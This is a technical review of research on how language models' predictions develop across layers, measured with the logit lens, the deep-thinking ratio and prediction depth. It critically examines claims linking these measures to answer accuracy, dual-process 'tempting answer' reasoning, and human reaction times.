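Suppose a test has one easy and one hard question, with 25 solutions to each. The solutions to the easy question have ratios spread evenly from 20 to 25 percent, and 90 percent of them are right. Those to the hard question have ratios from 10 to 15 percent, and 30 percent are right. Within each question, the ratio has no connection with being right. Five bins of ten solutions would still look like this:

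| Bin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ratio | 11% | 13% | 17.5% | 22% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 30% | 30% | 60% | 90% | 90% |

The correlation is 0.98, but in this example the easy question has more late-settling tokens, which is the opposite of harder questions settling later. If each question had its own bins, a positive correlation would mean that better solutions to the same question have more late-settling tokens. That wouldn't show that harder questions settle later either, since the solutions being compared would all answer the same question.

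The result also depends on how one measures distance from the final prediction. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium level, Chen and colleagues replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with two other measures:

| Distance measure | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| Cosine distance between vectors | 0.633 | 0.172 |
| KL divergence | −0.698 | 0.409 |

They attribute KL divergence's poor results to its asymmetry and numerical instability. They may be right, but they chose the measure with the best correlations on the same kind of test they use as evidence. With KL divergence, they would have concluded that late settling goes with wrong answers on AIME 2025.

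*Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar measure and raises the further concern that depth alone doesn't identify the important tokens, because so many tokens count as deep. It therefore combines depth with a separate method for finding tokens relevant to the answer.

### Choosing solutions by their first 50 tokens

Chen and colleagues also used the ratio to choose between solutions to the same question, which avoids the problem of mixing easy and hard questions. Their method, Think@n, starts 48 solutions and computes the deep-thinking ratio of the first 50 tokens of each. It continues only the half with the highest ratios and takes a majority vote on the answer. These are the accuracies of GPT-OSS-120B at medium level, in percent:

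| Solutions that vote | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 |
| Half with the highest ratio | 94.7 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 74.7 |
| Half with the highest self-certainty | 87.3 | 91.3 | 78.0 | 76.0 |
| Shortest half | 87.3 | 88.0 | 77.3 | 73.3 |

Think@n was at least as accurate as the full vote on every test, with about half the compute. It also matched or beat the full vote with a smaller Qwen3 model. Any rule that drops half of the solutions after 50 tokens would save about as much compute, so the accuracy is the more informative result. Choosing the shortest half did worse than Think@n on all four tests. Think@n also computes each solution's ratio over just 50 tokens, so total length can't lower the ratio directly. This is the best evidence that the ratio carries information beyond length.

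The gains are small, though. An AIME year has 30 problems, so two percentage points are less than one problem. Chen and colleagues also give two figures for the full vote on AIME 2025, 92.7 percent in one table and 90.0 in another, which differ by more than the gain over 92.7. The results don't include a vote among a random half of the solutions, which would isolate the effect of the ratio.

It is also odd that Think@n works with only the first 50 tokens of a solution, less than 1 percent of the average length for an AIME 2025 problem (about 6,400 tokens). Judging by the printed examples, the model is still restating the problem at that point. The ratio over those 50 tokens gave 94.7 percent accuracy, compared with 94.0 percent over the complete solution. If the model hasn't reached the difficult steps, the ratio can hardly be measuring effort on them. It may instead reflect how a solution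 begins, for example whether the model goes straight to equations or first describes the problem in words.

### Late settling with errors and with success

The studies of whole tests don't contradict the studies of single items, because questions within one test could settle at different layers even if an easy test and a hard one had the same average. The findings on whether late settling goes with right or wrong answers are harder to reconcile. In Baldock and colleagues' networks, late predictions were more often wrong, whereas Chen and colleagues associate late-settling tokens with right answers.

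Part of the explanation may be that most tokens in a written solution, unlike an image classifier's prediction, are not the answer. A solution full of "wait" and "maybe" has many ordinary words, which tend to settle early, while a direct solution has a larger share of numbers and symbols, which tend to settle late. The direct solution could therefore have a higher ratio even if every type of token settled at the same layer in both. One test would be to compare only the numbers that follow an equals sign.

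The definitions of settling can also order confident and unsure predictions differently. Prediction depth depends only on the top choice, so a near-tie tends to settle late because small changes can reverse it. The deep-thinking ratio compares whole distributions, so a confident prediction can settle later than an unsure one. Suppose the final output gives "Springfield" 100 percent. An earlier layer that spreads the rest of its probability over many other words counts as settled only if it gives "Springfield" at least about 29 percent. If the final output instead gives "Springfield" 50 percent and spreads the other 50 percent over the same words as the earlier layer, the divergence is only 0.31 even when the earlier layer gives "Springfield" no probability, so the unsure prediction counts as settled before its top choice has appeared.

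Self-certainty and low entropy correlate positively with accuracy, which means more confident solutions are also more often right. Confidence could therefore explain some of the link between late settling and accuracy. It can't explain all of it, because for Qwen3 on HMMT 2025, accuracy has a correlation of −0.801 with low entropy and 0.911 with the deep-thinking ratio. To separate late settling from confidence, researchers would need to compare equally long and confident solutions to the same question, and apply both definitions of settling to the same tokens.

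## Do models favour the tempting wrong answer first?

In dual-process theories, a quick, intuitive process suggests a tempting wrong answer, such as "Chicago" for the capital of Illinois, and a slower one corrects it to "Springfield". If a transformer's layers go through the same sequence, then on questions like this, called competitor items, the log-odds of the correct answer over the tempting one should be negative in earlier layers and positive by the end. On a control item, such as the capital of France with "Marseille" as the wrong answer, there should be no early dip below zero. Hu and colleagues found roughly this pattern on questions about capitals and animals, but differences in word frequency could produce much the same curves.

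Not all psychologists accept this account of human thinking either. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) mentions more recent work that credits some correct answers to "logical intuitions". A person with the right intuition may never lean towards "Chicago", so a model that favours "Springfield" from the start may still be answering as a person would.

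### From outputs to layers

Hagendorff and Fabi supplied the items for the first layer-by-layer test. They used 150 variants of the puzzles in the Cognitive Reflection Test and 50 trick questions based on a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills. In one puzzle, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more. The correct price for the rice cooker is $80, but subtracting $40 from $200 gives the tempting wrong answer of $160.

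One version of OpenAI's GPT-3 gave the tempting answer to 86.7 percent of the puzzles and the right one to 5.3 percent. When Hagendorff and Fabi removed the "more than" phrase from puzzles like the rice cooker one, the model got them all right, so simple arithmetic was not the problem. Older and smaller models mostly gave answers that were neither right nor tempting, and GPT-4 answered 97 percent of all 200 items correctly. These results come only from the models' outputs, so they don't show whether a model that got an item right had favoured the tempting answer at an earlier layer.

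Hu and Franke added statements to prompts to encourage deeper or shallower reasoning, some about personality and others about physical or social circumstances, and these appeared to shift the models' preferences between the two answers. They also used the logit lens to examine a small set of models. In early layers, the models tended to favour the tempting answer, even when they ended up with the correct one. Hu and Franke called this evidence suggestive, and in a 2025 study with Lepori they set out to test it on more models and tasks.

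### Eighteen models on five tasks

Hu and colleagues ran 18 language models, three sizes from each of six families, ranging from 124 million to 405 billion parameters. Each of the five text tasks had competitor and control items. The table lists the correct answer first in each pair.

| Task | Competitor item | Control item | Competitor and control items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, recall | Illinois: Springfield, Chicago | France: Paris, Marseille | 42 and 20 |
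| Capitals, recognition | The same, with both cities in the prompt | The same, with both cities in the prompt | 42 and 20 |
| Animals | Whale: mammal, fish | Salmon: fish, mammal | 6 and 13 |
| Gender cues | Carpenter who is a grandmother: woman, man | Carpenter who is a grandfather: man, woman | 40 and 40 |
| Syllogisms | Logic and belief disagree | Logic and belief agree, or the words are nonsense | 48 and 144 |

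In the recognition task, Hu and colleagues averaged over both orders of the two cities, so a preference for the city named last could not explain the result. The syllogism controls are less well matched, because two thirds of them use made-up words such as "pand" and "phrite". Those controls differ from the competitor items in vocabulary as well as in whether they involve a conflict.

Each item received two scores. Change of mind measures how far the log-odds fall below zero before recovering, and time to decision is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead. On capitals and animals, both scores were generally higher for competitor items. On gender cues and syllogisms, time to decision was higher but change of mind was not.

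This exception matters because change of mind is the most direct measure of an early lead for the wrong answer. Time to decision can also rise because tempting answers cause more errors, and an error counts as the last layer. Hu and colleagues report accuracy only for both kinds of item combined, so readers can't tell how much of the delay comes from errors.

Errors can also hide a preference for the tempting answer, because change of mind is zero when the log-odds fall steadily to the last layer. The results on gender cues and syllogisms could therefore come from models that never favour the tempting answer for long, or from models that still favour it at the last layer. Reporting change of mind only for items with a correct final answer would distinguish these explanations.

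### Small, medium and large models

Three models show the range of results on capitals recall. On competitor items, GPT-2, the smallest, favoured the largest city throughout. OLMo-2 13B favoured the largest city in the middle layers and the capital in later ones, as the dual-process account predicts. Llama-3.1 405B, the largest, favoured the capital throughout. On control items, all three favoured the correct city throughout.

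Across all the models, change of mind tended to be highest at medium sizes. The gap in time to decision between competitor and control items shrank as models grew, and the largest models settled earliest on both. Plausibly, a small model hasn't learned the capital, a large one retrieves it easily, and a medium one has learned it but needs more layers to rank it above the bigger city. Hagendorff and Fabi found a similar pattern in model outputs, where tempting errors were most common in models between the weakest and the strongest.

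However, medium-sized models also had higher change-of-mind scores on control items, which have no tempting wrong answer, so part of the effect of size must have another cause. One possible cause is noisy readings in the middle layers. The gap in time to decision could also shrink just because larger models make fewer errors on competitor items.

Other work on syllogisms supports the idea that tempting wrong answers have less effect on stronger models, at least on their output. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared 14 models on arguments where logic and belief agreed or disagreed. Twelve models did better when the two agreed. The advantage was under 2 percentage points in the strongest models and up to 46.9 points in weaker ones.

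### A tempting answer or a common word

The tempting answer to a capitals question is always the largest city in the country or state, and that city's name is usually common in writing. "Chicago" is probably a more common word than "Springfield", and "Paris" is certainly more common than "Marseille". If early layers simply favour the more common of two city names, whatever the question, the log-odds would start out negative for Illinois and positive for France even without an intuitive answer. The same could happen with the animal questions, because "fish" is a more common word than "mammal" and is the wrong answer for a whale but the right one for a salmon.

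The control items provide some support for this explanation. GPT-2 favoured the correct city across its layers, apparently including the lowest ones, where it is unlikely to have retrieved the capital of France yet. The explanation also fits gender cues and syllogisms, the two tasks on which competitor items did not have higher change-of-mind scores. Gender cues use "man" and "woman" as answers in both conditions, but swap which one is correct. If about as many of the professions are mostly male as mostly female, each word is the wrong answer equally often in both conditions, so its frequency can't create a difference between them. Syllogisms always use "valid" and "invalid" as answers.

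Llama-3.1 405B favoured the capital throughout, which is evidence against the frequency explanation, at least as a general rule. The logit lens, which Hu and colleagues used, also may not favour common words in early layers at all. Gupta and colleagues found early guesses such as "the" with the tuned lens, but mostly rare tokens with the logit lens. Their findings don't show how the logit lens ranks two city names.

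Frequency may also be part of what makes an answer tempting. Hu and colleagues chose the largest cities because people often judge by what they recognise or what comes to mind easily, and people recognise names that they have often seen. The useful question is therefore whether the early lead depends on what the prompt asks. To find out, researchers could read the same two cities after a question to which neither is the answer, such as the capital of Ohio, and subtract those log-odds at every layer. With made-up numbers:

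| Layer | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds after "The capital of Illinois is" | −1.5 | −2.0 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| Log-odds after "The capital of Ohio is" | −1.5 | −1.6 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Difference | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 3.0 |

Here "Chicago" has a clear lead at layer 18, but four fifths of that lead also appears when the question is about Ohio. After the Ohio lead is subtracted, "Springfield" overtakes "Chicago" between layers 18 and 24 instead of between 24 and 30. If "Chicago" never led after the subtraction, its early lead would be due to the names alone.

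A lead that remains after this subtraction could still come from a general association between Illinois and Chicago. A prompt such as "One city in Illinois is" would test for that. If "Chicago" led by just as much at layer 18 with that prompt, the model would not yet be treating it as an answer to the question about the capital.

Hu and colleagues' check with the tuned lens doesn't settle the matter. It found that measures from the two lenses predict human data similarly well, but it didn't compare change of mind or time to decision on competitor and control items. The tuned lens would also be a poor control for frequency, because the constant it adds at each layer can itself favour common words.

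### Holding the two answers fixed

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) avoids much of the problem by using the same pair of answers in both conditions. In one prompt, "doctor" is defined as "forest", and the model must give a word related to "doctor" under that definition. The right answer is "forest", and the tempting one is "hospital". The neutral prompt is the same except that a word such as "class" replaces "doctor". A general preference for "hospital", due for example to how common the word is, affects both results and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

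For this item, the log-odds of "forest" over "hospital" at the output of Gemma-2-2B-Instruct averaged 16.64 in the neutral prompts and fell to 8.03 in the conflict prompt. "Forest" was still about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital", so the interference would not have shown up in a count of errors. Average interference was positive in all 11 models that Wang tested, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71.

Wang also measured how strongly each model preferred the tempting word when the prompt contained no new definition. A stronger preference was associated with more interference, even in a regression that adjusted for the difference in word frequency, which had a separate effect. But the association with preference was absent for words redefined as their opposites, such as "small" meaning "big", which Wang considers the closest equivalent of the Stroop task.

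These measurements come from the output, so they don't show which answer the model favoured at earlier layers. Reading "forest" and "hospital" at each layer for both prompts would extend Wang's method to those layers. Any bias of the lens towards either word would also cancel out if it were the same in both prompts.

In a separate experiment on words redefined as their opposites, Wang copied vectors from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt in five small models. Copying them at the defined word, its new meaning and the later question restored 92 to 106 percent of the lost log-odds. Wang then replaced the vector for the new meaning with one from a different item. This restored less of the lost log-odds because, although the tempting word's score still fell, the right answer's score fell much further than with the matching vector.

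A dip in a log-odds curve can mean either that the tempting answer gained support or that the right answer lost it. Only the first fits the idea of an intuitive answer taking the lead. Plotting the two probabilities separately would show which happened.

### When the prompt creates the conflict

In the capitals questions, two facts from a model's training compete. In other tasks, the prompt conflicts with a habit from training. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts that called for a one-word answer, such as one asking for the capital of France, and told it not to use the obvious word. Rana first measured the probability of that word without the ban. When that probability was below 20 percent, the model broke the ban in 5 percent of samples. When it was 80 percent or more, the model broke the ban in 44 percent.

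Rana then followed the forbidden word through the model's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, with the logit lens. Up to layer 21, its probability was close to zero with and without the ban. Between layers 22 and 27, it rose. In prompts where the model obeyed, it peaked around layer 25 and then fell, and in those where the model disobeyed, it kept rising. These are the final probabilities for prompts where the word was very likely without the ban:

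| | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Model obeyed | 93% | 22% |
| Model disobeyed | 94% | 86% |

When the model obeys the ban, the forbidden word's rise and fall resembles a change of mind. Word frequency can't explain it, because the forbidden word is the same with and without the ban. But the rise and fall happens entirely in the last six layers, so a comparison with human thinking would have to treat the first 22 layers as preparation, or assume that the lens can't read the word in them.

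Some of the separation also follows from how Rana sorted the prompts. Rana grouped them by whether the model's most probable answer contained the forbidden word, so the curves had to be apart at the end, but how late they separated is informative. Rana supported the late timing by copying vectors from the run without the ban into the run with it. Where the model had obeyed the ban, doing this in layers 20 to 27 raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 38 percentage points, while doing it in early layers had no effect.

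Telling the model not to use the word made the word more probable in 27 percent of the failures and 13 percent of the successes.

Halawi and colleagues (2023) described cases of the opposite outcome, in which false examples in a prompt override an answer that was correct at earlier layers. As with the forbidden word, the answer from training may come first and the influence of the prompt later. If so, whether the early answer is wrong depends on whether the prompt is misleading. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) also used the logit lens on prompts with corrupted examples, and found strong signs that models resolve the conflict in the final layers.

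If models always used associations from training before information in the prompt, they should clearly change their answer when given gender cues. They would first favour "man" because of "carpenter", then switch to "woman" because of "grandmother" in the prompt. Hu and colleagues did not find higher change-of-mind scores on this task, so either the rule doesn't hold here or errors obscured the pattern.

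Conflicts between facts learned in training can also show up late. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) compared a version of the 48-layer GPT2-XL trained on conflicting facts with one trained on clean facts. Measured with the logit lens, the entropy of the two models' predictions fell similarly through the middle layers and differed only from layer 40. But entropy doesn't show which answer is ahead. A 60–40 split between two cities has the same entropy whichever city is ahead, so one could have overtaken the other well before layer 40 without causing a difference in entropy.

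### Belief against logic

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) used a different method to study the conflict between logic and belief in Hu and colleagues' syllogism items. A valid argument can have a false conclusion. For example, if all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, it follows that some dogs are cats. Without writing out its reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judged 98 to 100 percent of arguments correctly when logic and belief agreed, but 61 to 68 percent when they disagreed.

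The dual-process account predicts that belief affects the judgment at earlier layers than logic does. To see where each has an effect, Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for arguments it called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. They made a similar vector for statements it called true or false. They added or subtracted these vectors at one layer at a time and counted how many judgments flipped. Both vectors flipped few judgments in early layers and nearly all in late ones, and their effects peaked at similar layers.

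This gives no sign that belief comes first, but it doesn't test the order directly. Bertolazzi and colleagues took each vector from the position just before the model's answer and tested it on its own task. Both vectors may therefore mainly affect the choice between two answer words, which would happen late whether the question was about truth or logic.

Their other results suggest a different explanation for belief bias. The vectors for truth and validity point in similar directions, and adding the truth vector in some late layers can flip a model's judgment of validity. Across models and prompts, belief bias tended to be stronger when the two vectors were more similar. A model that partly confuses truth with validity could make the same errors as a hasty person without going through an intuitive stage. It could also lack the tempting answer's early lead and later reversal, which change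 of mind measures, as in Hu and colleagues' results on syllogisms.

### A Stroop task inside a model

*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used a version of the Stroop task with two coloured words in a row to test a model that reads images. When the second word named a different colour from its ink, the model was wrong 17.5 percent of the time if the first word had matched its ink, but 2.5 percent of the time if the first word had also conflicted. Psychologists call this improvement after a conflict "conflict adaptation".

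The researchers found internal features in layers 24 and 25 that were more active when both words conflicted. Removing these features raised the error rates to 59.2 and 20.8 percent, but had little effect when the second word matched its ink. The features seem to help the model deal with conflict, perhaps by suppressing the printed word. After the removal, the model also sometimes answered "ink" instead of a colour, which it had never done before, so the removal may have disrupted more than the handling of conflict. The experiment also doesn't show which colour the model favoured before layer 24. Reading the probabilities of the printed word and the ink colour at each layer would test whether the model favours the printed word first.

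## Does the depth of the answer predict human reaction times?

Measures of how a transformer's prediction changes across its layers can improve predictions of how long people take to answer the same question, even after accounting for the model's final output. Most of the evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, but the measures that help in their results are often sums of entropy or probability over all the layers. These sums don't count the layers the model needs to reach its answer, so they only indirectly support the idea that an answer reached in a later layer is like a slow human response.

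The detailed results below come from *Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025), which tested three sizes of Llama-2 and two vision transformers. A later revision covers 18 language models and the same two vision transformers.

### The human data

| Task | People | Items | Measures of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, recall | 56 | 42 | Response time, typing patterns |
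| Capitals, recognition | 41 | 42 | Response time |
| Animals | 108 | 19 | Response time, mouse movements |
| Syllogisms | Not identified | 192 | Response time |
| Distorted images | 4 to 10 per set | 17 sets of images | Response time |

Hu and colleagues ran the two capitals experiments online and took the other data from earlier studies. People in the capitals experiments saw competitor items, such as Illinois, but no control items, such as France. The capitals data can therefore show which of these 42 questions take longest, but not whether a tempting wrong answer slows people down.

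In the recall experiment, people typed the capital into a box, and the response time ran from when the question appeared to when they submitted the answer. This includes typing, so "Springfield" will usually take longer than "Salem" even if both come to mind equally fast. Hu and colleagues therefore also recorded the first keypress after the box was last empty. If someone types "Chic", deletes it and types "Springfield", this is the moment when they press S. It's a better measure of thinking time, but because of a technical problem it's available for only 30 of the 56 people. The researchers used the number of backspaces, four in this example, as a sign of uncertainty.

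The recognition experiment avoids typing. People saw both cities and pressed one of two keys.

The animal data came from Kieslich and colleagues, who in 2020 tracked people's mouse movements as they chose between two categories for each animal. A path that bends towards "fish" before ending at "mammal" suggests that the person leaned towards "fish" for a while. Hu and colleagues measured how far each path strayed from a straight line, how often it reversed horizontally and when the mouse accelerated most. The models received English translations of the original German materials.

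The image data came from a 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues, in which people sorted stylised or degraded pictures into 16 categories such as "chair" and "dog".

### Adding one measure to the final output

The test compares two regressions. The baseline predicts the logarithm of a person's response time from four readings at the model's last layer: the entropy, the reciprocal rank of the correct answer, its log probability and the log-odds of the answer. It also includes every interaction between them, which makes 15 terms, and a separate intercept for each person, because some people are slower on everything. The other regression adds one dynamic measure, x:

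Baseline: log RT = person's intercept + 15 final-layer terms + error

With x: log RT = person's intercept + 15 final-layer terms + b·x + error

Hu and colleagues fit these only to trials that people answered correctly. They run a similar comparison for accuracy, using all trials.

Answer depth has to improve on the baseline because the model's final output already predicts human effort and overlaps with answer depth. If a late answer only reflected the model's final uncertainty, answer depth would add almost nothing to the baseline.

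In the revised version, Hu and colleagues compare the regressions with a Bayes factor, the probability of the data under the regression with x divided by their probability under the baseline. They use log 3, about 1.10, as a reference line. If the log Bayes factor is above it, the data are more than three times as probable with x as without it. Someone who first thought the two regressions equally likely would then give the one with x a probability above 75 percent. If the log Bayes factor is below −1.10, the data are more than three times as probable under the baseline.

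The earlier version uses likelihood-ratio tests and BIC, a score that penalises extra terms. A standard approximation connects these to the Bayes factor:

log BF ≈ (BIC without x − BIC with x) / 2 = (G − log n) / 2

G is twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding x, and n is the number of responses. For response times in capitals recognition, the best measure from Llama-2 7B had a G of 12.95. The paper reports this value as F, which is nearly equal to G with this many responses. The 41 people gave at most 1,722 responses. If 1,500 of them were usable (n = 1,500), the log Bayes factor would be 2.8, so the data would be about 17 times as probable with x as without it.

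Even so, the effect is small. With the same 1,500 responses, a G of 12.95 means that x explains just under 1 percent of the variation in single response times that the baseline leaves unexplained. The Bayes factor also does not show the direction of the effect. If people were faster on questions where the model reached its answer at a later layer, b would be negative and the Bayes factor could be just as high, although this would contradict the comparison between layer depth and reaction time.

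A measure could also predict response times better than the final layer because it includes another layer that matches people better. If the log-odds at layer 20 predict response times better than those at layer 40, a sum over all 40 layers might beat the final-layer baseline because it includes layer 20, even if the order of the layers doesn't matter. The revised version therefore also includes static measures from the middle layers. Overall, it finds that dynamic measures improve the prediction of human processing relative to static ones.

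### Which measures help

The earlier version gives test statistics for the best measures from Llama-2 7B:

| Task | Human measure | Best model measures | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Accuracy (exact spelling) | Sum of the reciprocal rank | 43.51 |
| | | Layer where the reciprocal rank rises most | 40.14 |
| Recall | Backspaces | Layer that boosts the answer most | 21.45 |
| | | Layer where the log-odds rise most | 20.50 |
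| Recognition | Accuracy | Layer where the log-odds rise most | 25.34 |
| | | Layer that boosts the answer most | 23.18 |
| Recognition | Response time | Layer that boosts the answer most | 12.95 |
| Syllogisms | Accuracy | Sum of the log probability | 14.68 |
| Syllogisms | Response time when logic and belief disagree | Sum of the log probability | 10.08 |

Hu and colleagues had predicted the difference between recall and recognition. To recall a capital, a person needs it to come to mind, so the model's support for that one city should matter most. When both cities are on the screen, the comparison between them should matter more. The best measures for predicting accuracy changed as expected, from the rank of the correct answer in recall to its log-odds against the other city in recognition. The larger Llama-2 models generally showed the same pattern. This is some of the better evidence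 that the measures capture something specific, because a general index of difficulty would not be expected to change with the task.

In the animals task, predictions improved most for response time and the moment of greatest mouse acceleration. The improvements came from measures of the model's confidence in the right category, that category's lead over the wrong one, and boosting. The lead and boosting measures helped somewhat less in Llama-2 70B.

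Syllogisms gave the least consistent results. No measure from Llama-2 13B improved on the baseline, while some from the 70B model improved predictions of response time but not of accuracy. All three models performed at about chance on these arguments, and people did only slightly better. A dynamic measure that predicts human response time here might reflect the wording of the arguments or how believable their conclusions are. It can't reflect how long the model needed to find the right answer, since the model mostly wasn't finding it.

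The two vision transformers showed the most widespread gains. In ViT-Base, the larger one, summed entropy significantly improved the prediction of accuracy in 16 of the 17 image sets and of response time in 12. In ViT-Small, the best measures for response time were the summed reciprocal rank, which improved its prediction in all 17 sets, and the summed log probability, which did so in 15. In the 12 sets where the degree of image degradation varied, these regressions also accounted for it.

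Larger models don't reliably give better predictions. The three Llama-2 sizes show no steady trend, and Hu and colleagues conclude from the full set of models that larger ones don't always process items in a more human-like way.

### Layers and sums

Some of these dynamic measures are times, in the sense that their value is a layer number, while the sums are magnitudes that combine duration and size.

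In a 20-layer model, the entropy might be 3 bits for the first four layers and zero afterwards on one question, and 1 bit for the first 12 layers and zero afterwards on another. Both have a summed entropy of 12 bits, although the first prediction becomes certain at layer 5 and the second at layer 13. The sum can still carry information about timing, because if every question started at the same entropy and fell to zero in a single step, the sum would be proportional to the number of layers before the fall. But a regression that contains only the sum can't show whether timing is the part that matters.

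The vision results and the response-time result for syllogisms are all based on sums. The best support for treating layers as times comes from the results on capitals, where layer numbers were the best predictors of recognition times and backspaces.

In the earlier version, the layer measures mark either the steepest change in a curve or the strongest boost to the correct answer. The wrong answer, "Chicago", can still be ahead at that point. The recognition result therefore links human response time to the layer where the model adds the most evidence for the correct answer, which may not be the layer where it reaches that answer.

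Layer numbers also vary too little in some tasks. On the syllogisms, Hu and colleagues couldn't test two of the layer measures from Llama-2 7B and one from the 13B model, because each had the same value for every item. Both vision transformers have only 12 layers, so the layer of steepest change can take at most 11 values, while a sum can take a different value for every image. Some of the advantage of sums may come from this finer scale.

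*The Depth of a Prediction* tested both kinds of measure against reading times, using words held out from the regression fits. Three measures that each pick out a single layer (prediction depth, the layer of the largest drop in surprisal, and a settling depth) had almost no effect, changing the fit by between −0.01 and 0.01 thousandths of a nat per word. Average surprisal over all layers improved it by 0.14 thousandths, and a different timing measure, which averages the positions of all the changes across the layers, improved it by 0.26. So timing may matter in reading even though no single layer captures it.

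### The settling layer of a vision model

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* uses the layer at which the model's choice settles, called the "solution layer". On its odd-one-out task, people took longer on trials with a later solution layer. Average times ranged from 3.2 seconds in the fastest group of trials to 4.2 seconds in the slowest.

When the researchers controlled for the model's confidence, the partial correlation between solution layer and response time was 0.159. This figure seems to be based on single trials, because the reported p-value would require roughly 1,500 data points, whereas the correlation of 0.796 was between group averages. If so, the solution layer accounts for about 2.5 percent of the variation in single-trial response times that confidence leaves unexplained. The drop from 0.796 to 0.159 doesn't show how much of the link is due to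 confidence, because averaging over trials also affects the size of a correlation.

A correlation of this size isn't unusual in vision. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.150 for a recurrent model, which can spend more time on some images than on others. That figure is for the 60 percent of images that people labelled fastest.

The control for confidence is also imperfect. The researchers found the solution layer by comparing the similarity of the images' vectors at each layer, but measured confidence using the model's estimates of its own uncertainty about distances in the scene. Near-ties in similarity at the last layer would tend to produce late solution layers, and the confidence score may not reflect them. A stricter test would add the last layer's difference in similarity to the regression.

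People also approach the task very differently from the model. They move their eyes between the pictures for several seconds, while the model processes them together in one forward pass. The researchers acknowledge that the difficulty of the trials alone may explain the match, without any similarity in how people and the model solve them.

### Many responses to few questions

The recall experiment produced up to 2,352 responses to 42 questions. Each dynamic measure has one value per question, so it has only 42 values to explain differences in human response time.

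The regressions for capitals and animals have an intercept for each person but none for each question. Suppose everyone is slow on Vermont for a reason unrelated to the model, such as the spelling of "Montpelier". The regression treats each slow response to Vermont as separate evidence, and any measure that happens to be high for Vermont will look useful. For a measure that has no real connection with response time, the expected value of G is then roughly

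expected G = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of responses per question, and ρ is the share of the unexplained variation that comes from stable differences between questions. Without such differences, the expected value is 1. With 30 correct responses per question and a ρ of 0.1, it is 3.9. A measure with no predictive value would then reach 12.95, the value in the recognition result, about 7 percent of the time, compared with about 0.03 percent without such differences.

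This calculation shows that the strength of the evidence depends on ρ, which the regression leaves out. It doesn't refute the result, because the value of ρ is a guess. Adding an intercept for each question would account for ρ. The syllogism regressions do have intercepts for items, because the data don't identify the participants.

The animals are an even harder case. One group of participants clicked on the category, and the other only moved the mouse to it. For each group, the baseline fits 16 coefficients to the final-layer measures, but there are only 19 animals. If none of the terms is redundant, the baseline can match almost any pattern of average response times, leaving a dynamic measure only three independent differences between animals to explain.

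Hu and colleagues made 1,010 comparisons across all tasks, models and measures. Judging by the design, about 600 involved text and 400 involved images. They corrected for the number of comparisons with a procedure that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, even when the tests are correlated, so the number is not a serious problem in itself. But the correction depends on accurate p-values, and those for capitals and animals may be far too small if stable differences between questions are large.

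### Causes that people and models share

A rare or long name could slow people down and also change a model's layer measures, even if people and the model process the question differently. Suppose the frequency of a capital's name has a correlation of −0.5 with both human response time and the layer where the model's answer appears. If nothing else connects response time and layer, they will still have a correlation of 0.25, which will disappear once the researchers control for frequency.

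The baseline provides only part of that control. Common names tend to have higher final log probabilities, so the final-layer terms absorb some of the effect of frequency. But the regressions don't include frequency itself or the length of the names. Length is a particular concern in the recall experiment, because long names take longer to type and may be split into more tokens. Hu and colleagues read only the first token, and the layer at which a fragment such as "Mont" gains support may depend on how many other words begin with it.

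The baseline can create a similar problem because it contains products of different final-layer measures but no squares. If people slow down sharply only when the correct answer is very improbable, a straight line will fit the relationship between reaction time and final log probability badly. A dynamic measure that correlates with final log probability may then improve the fit just by capturing some of the curve. *The Depth of a Prediction* controlled for word frequency, word length and the square of the final surprisal, so such controls are practical.

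Hu and colleagues describe their results as prediction and "not yet *explanation*" of human behaviour. They also leave open whether a forward pass is more like one person's processing or an aggregate over many people. If a model assigns "Chicago" a probability of 40 percent at layer 18, this might correspond to a stage that most people pass through, or to the 40 percent of people who think of Chicago and stop there. Response times from correct trials exclude the people who stopped at Chicago, so they can test only part of this comparison.

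An experiment that changes how long people have to think would be more informative than another correlation. Hu and colleagues suggest putting people under time pressure, or giving them a distracting task, and testing whether their answers look more like the predictions of earlier layers. The questions would be the same with and without the pressure, so the length of a name couldn't produce the shift by itself. Familiarity still might, because hurried people and early layers may both favour the more common name. Questions that use the same pair of answers but swap which one is correct, as the gender cues do, would avoid this problem.

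## Do earlier layers match faster human responses in reading and in the brain?

In several English datasets, predictions from a model's early layers match fast human responses best, and predictions from its late layers match slower ones. Brain recordings show a similar order. But the pattern does not hold for some texts, languages and brain responses. Much of it could arise because early layers and fast responses both depend mainly on the word itself and the words closest to it.

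These findings concern stages of processing. Researchers use the same layer for every word and compare human measures, so the results can't show whether the model needs more layers for words that people read slowly.

### Surprisal and four human measures

Because people read improbable words more slowly, reading researchers work with a word's surprisal:

surprisal = −log p(word | preceding words)

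With base-2 logarithms, a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The probability usually comes from a language model's last layer, but a lens can compute one from any layer.

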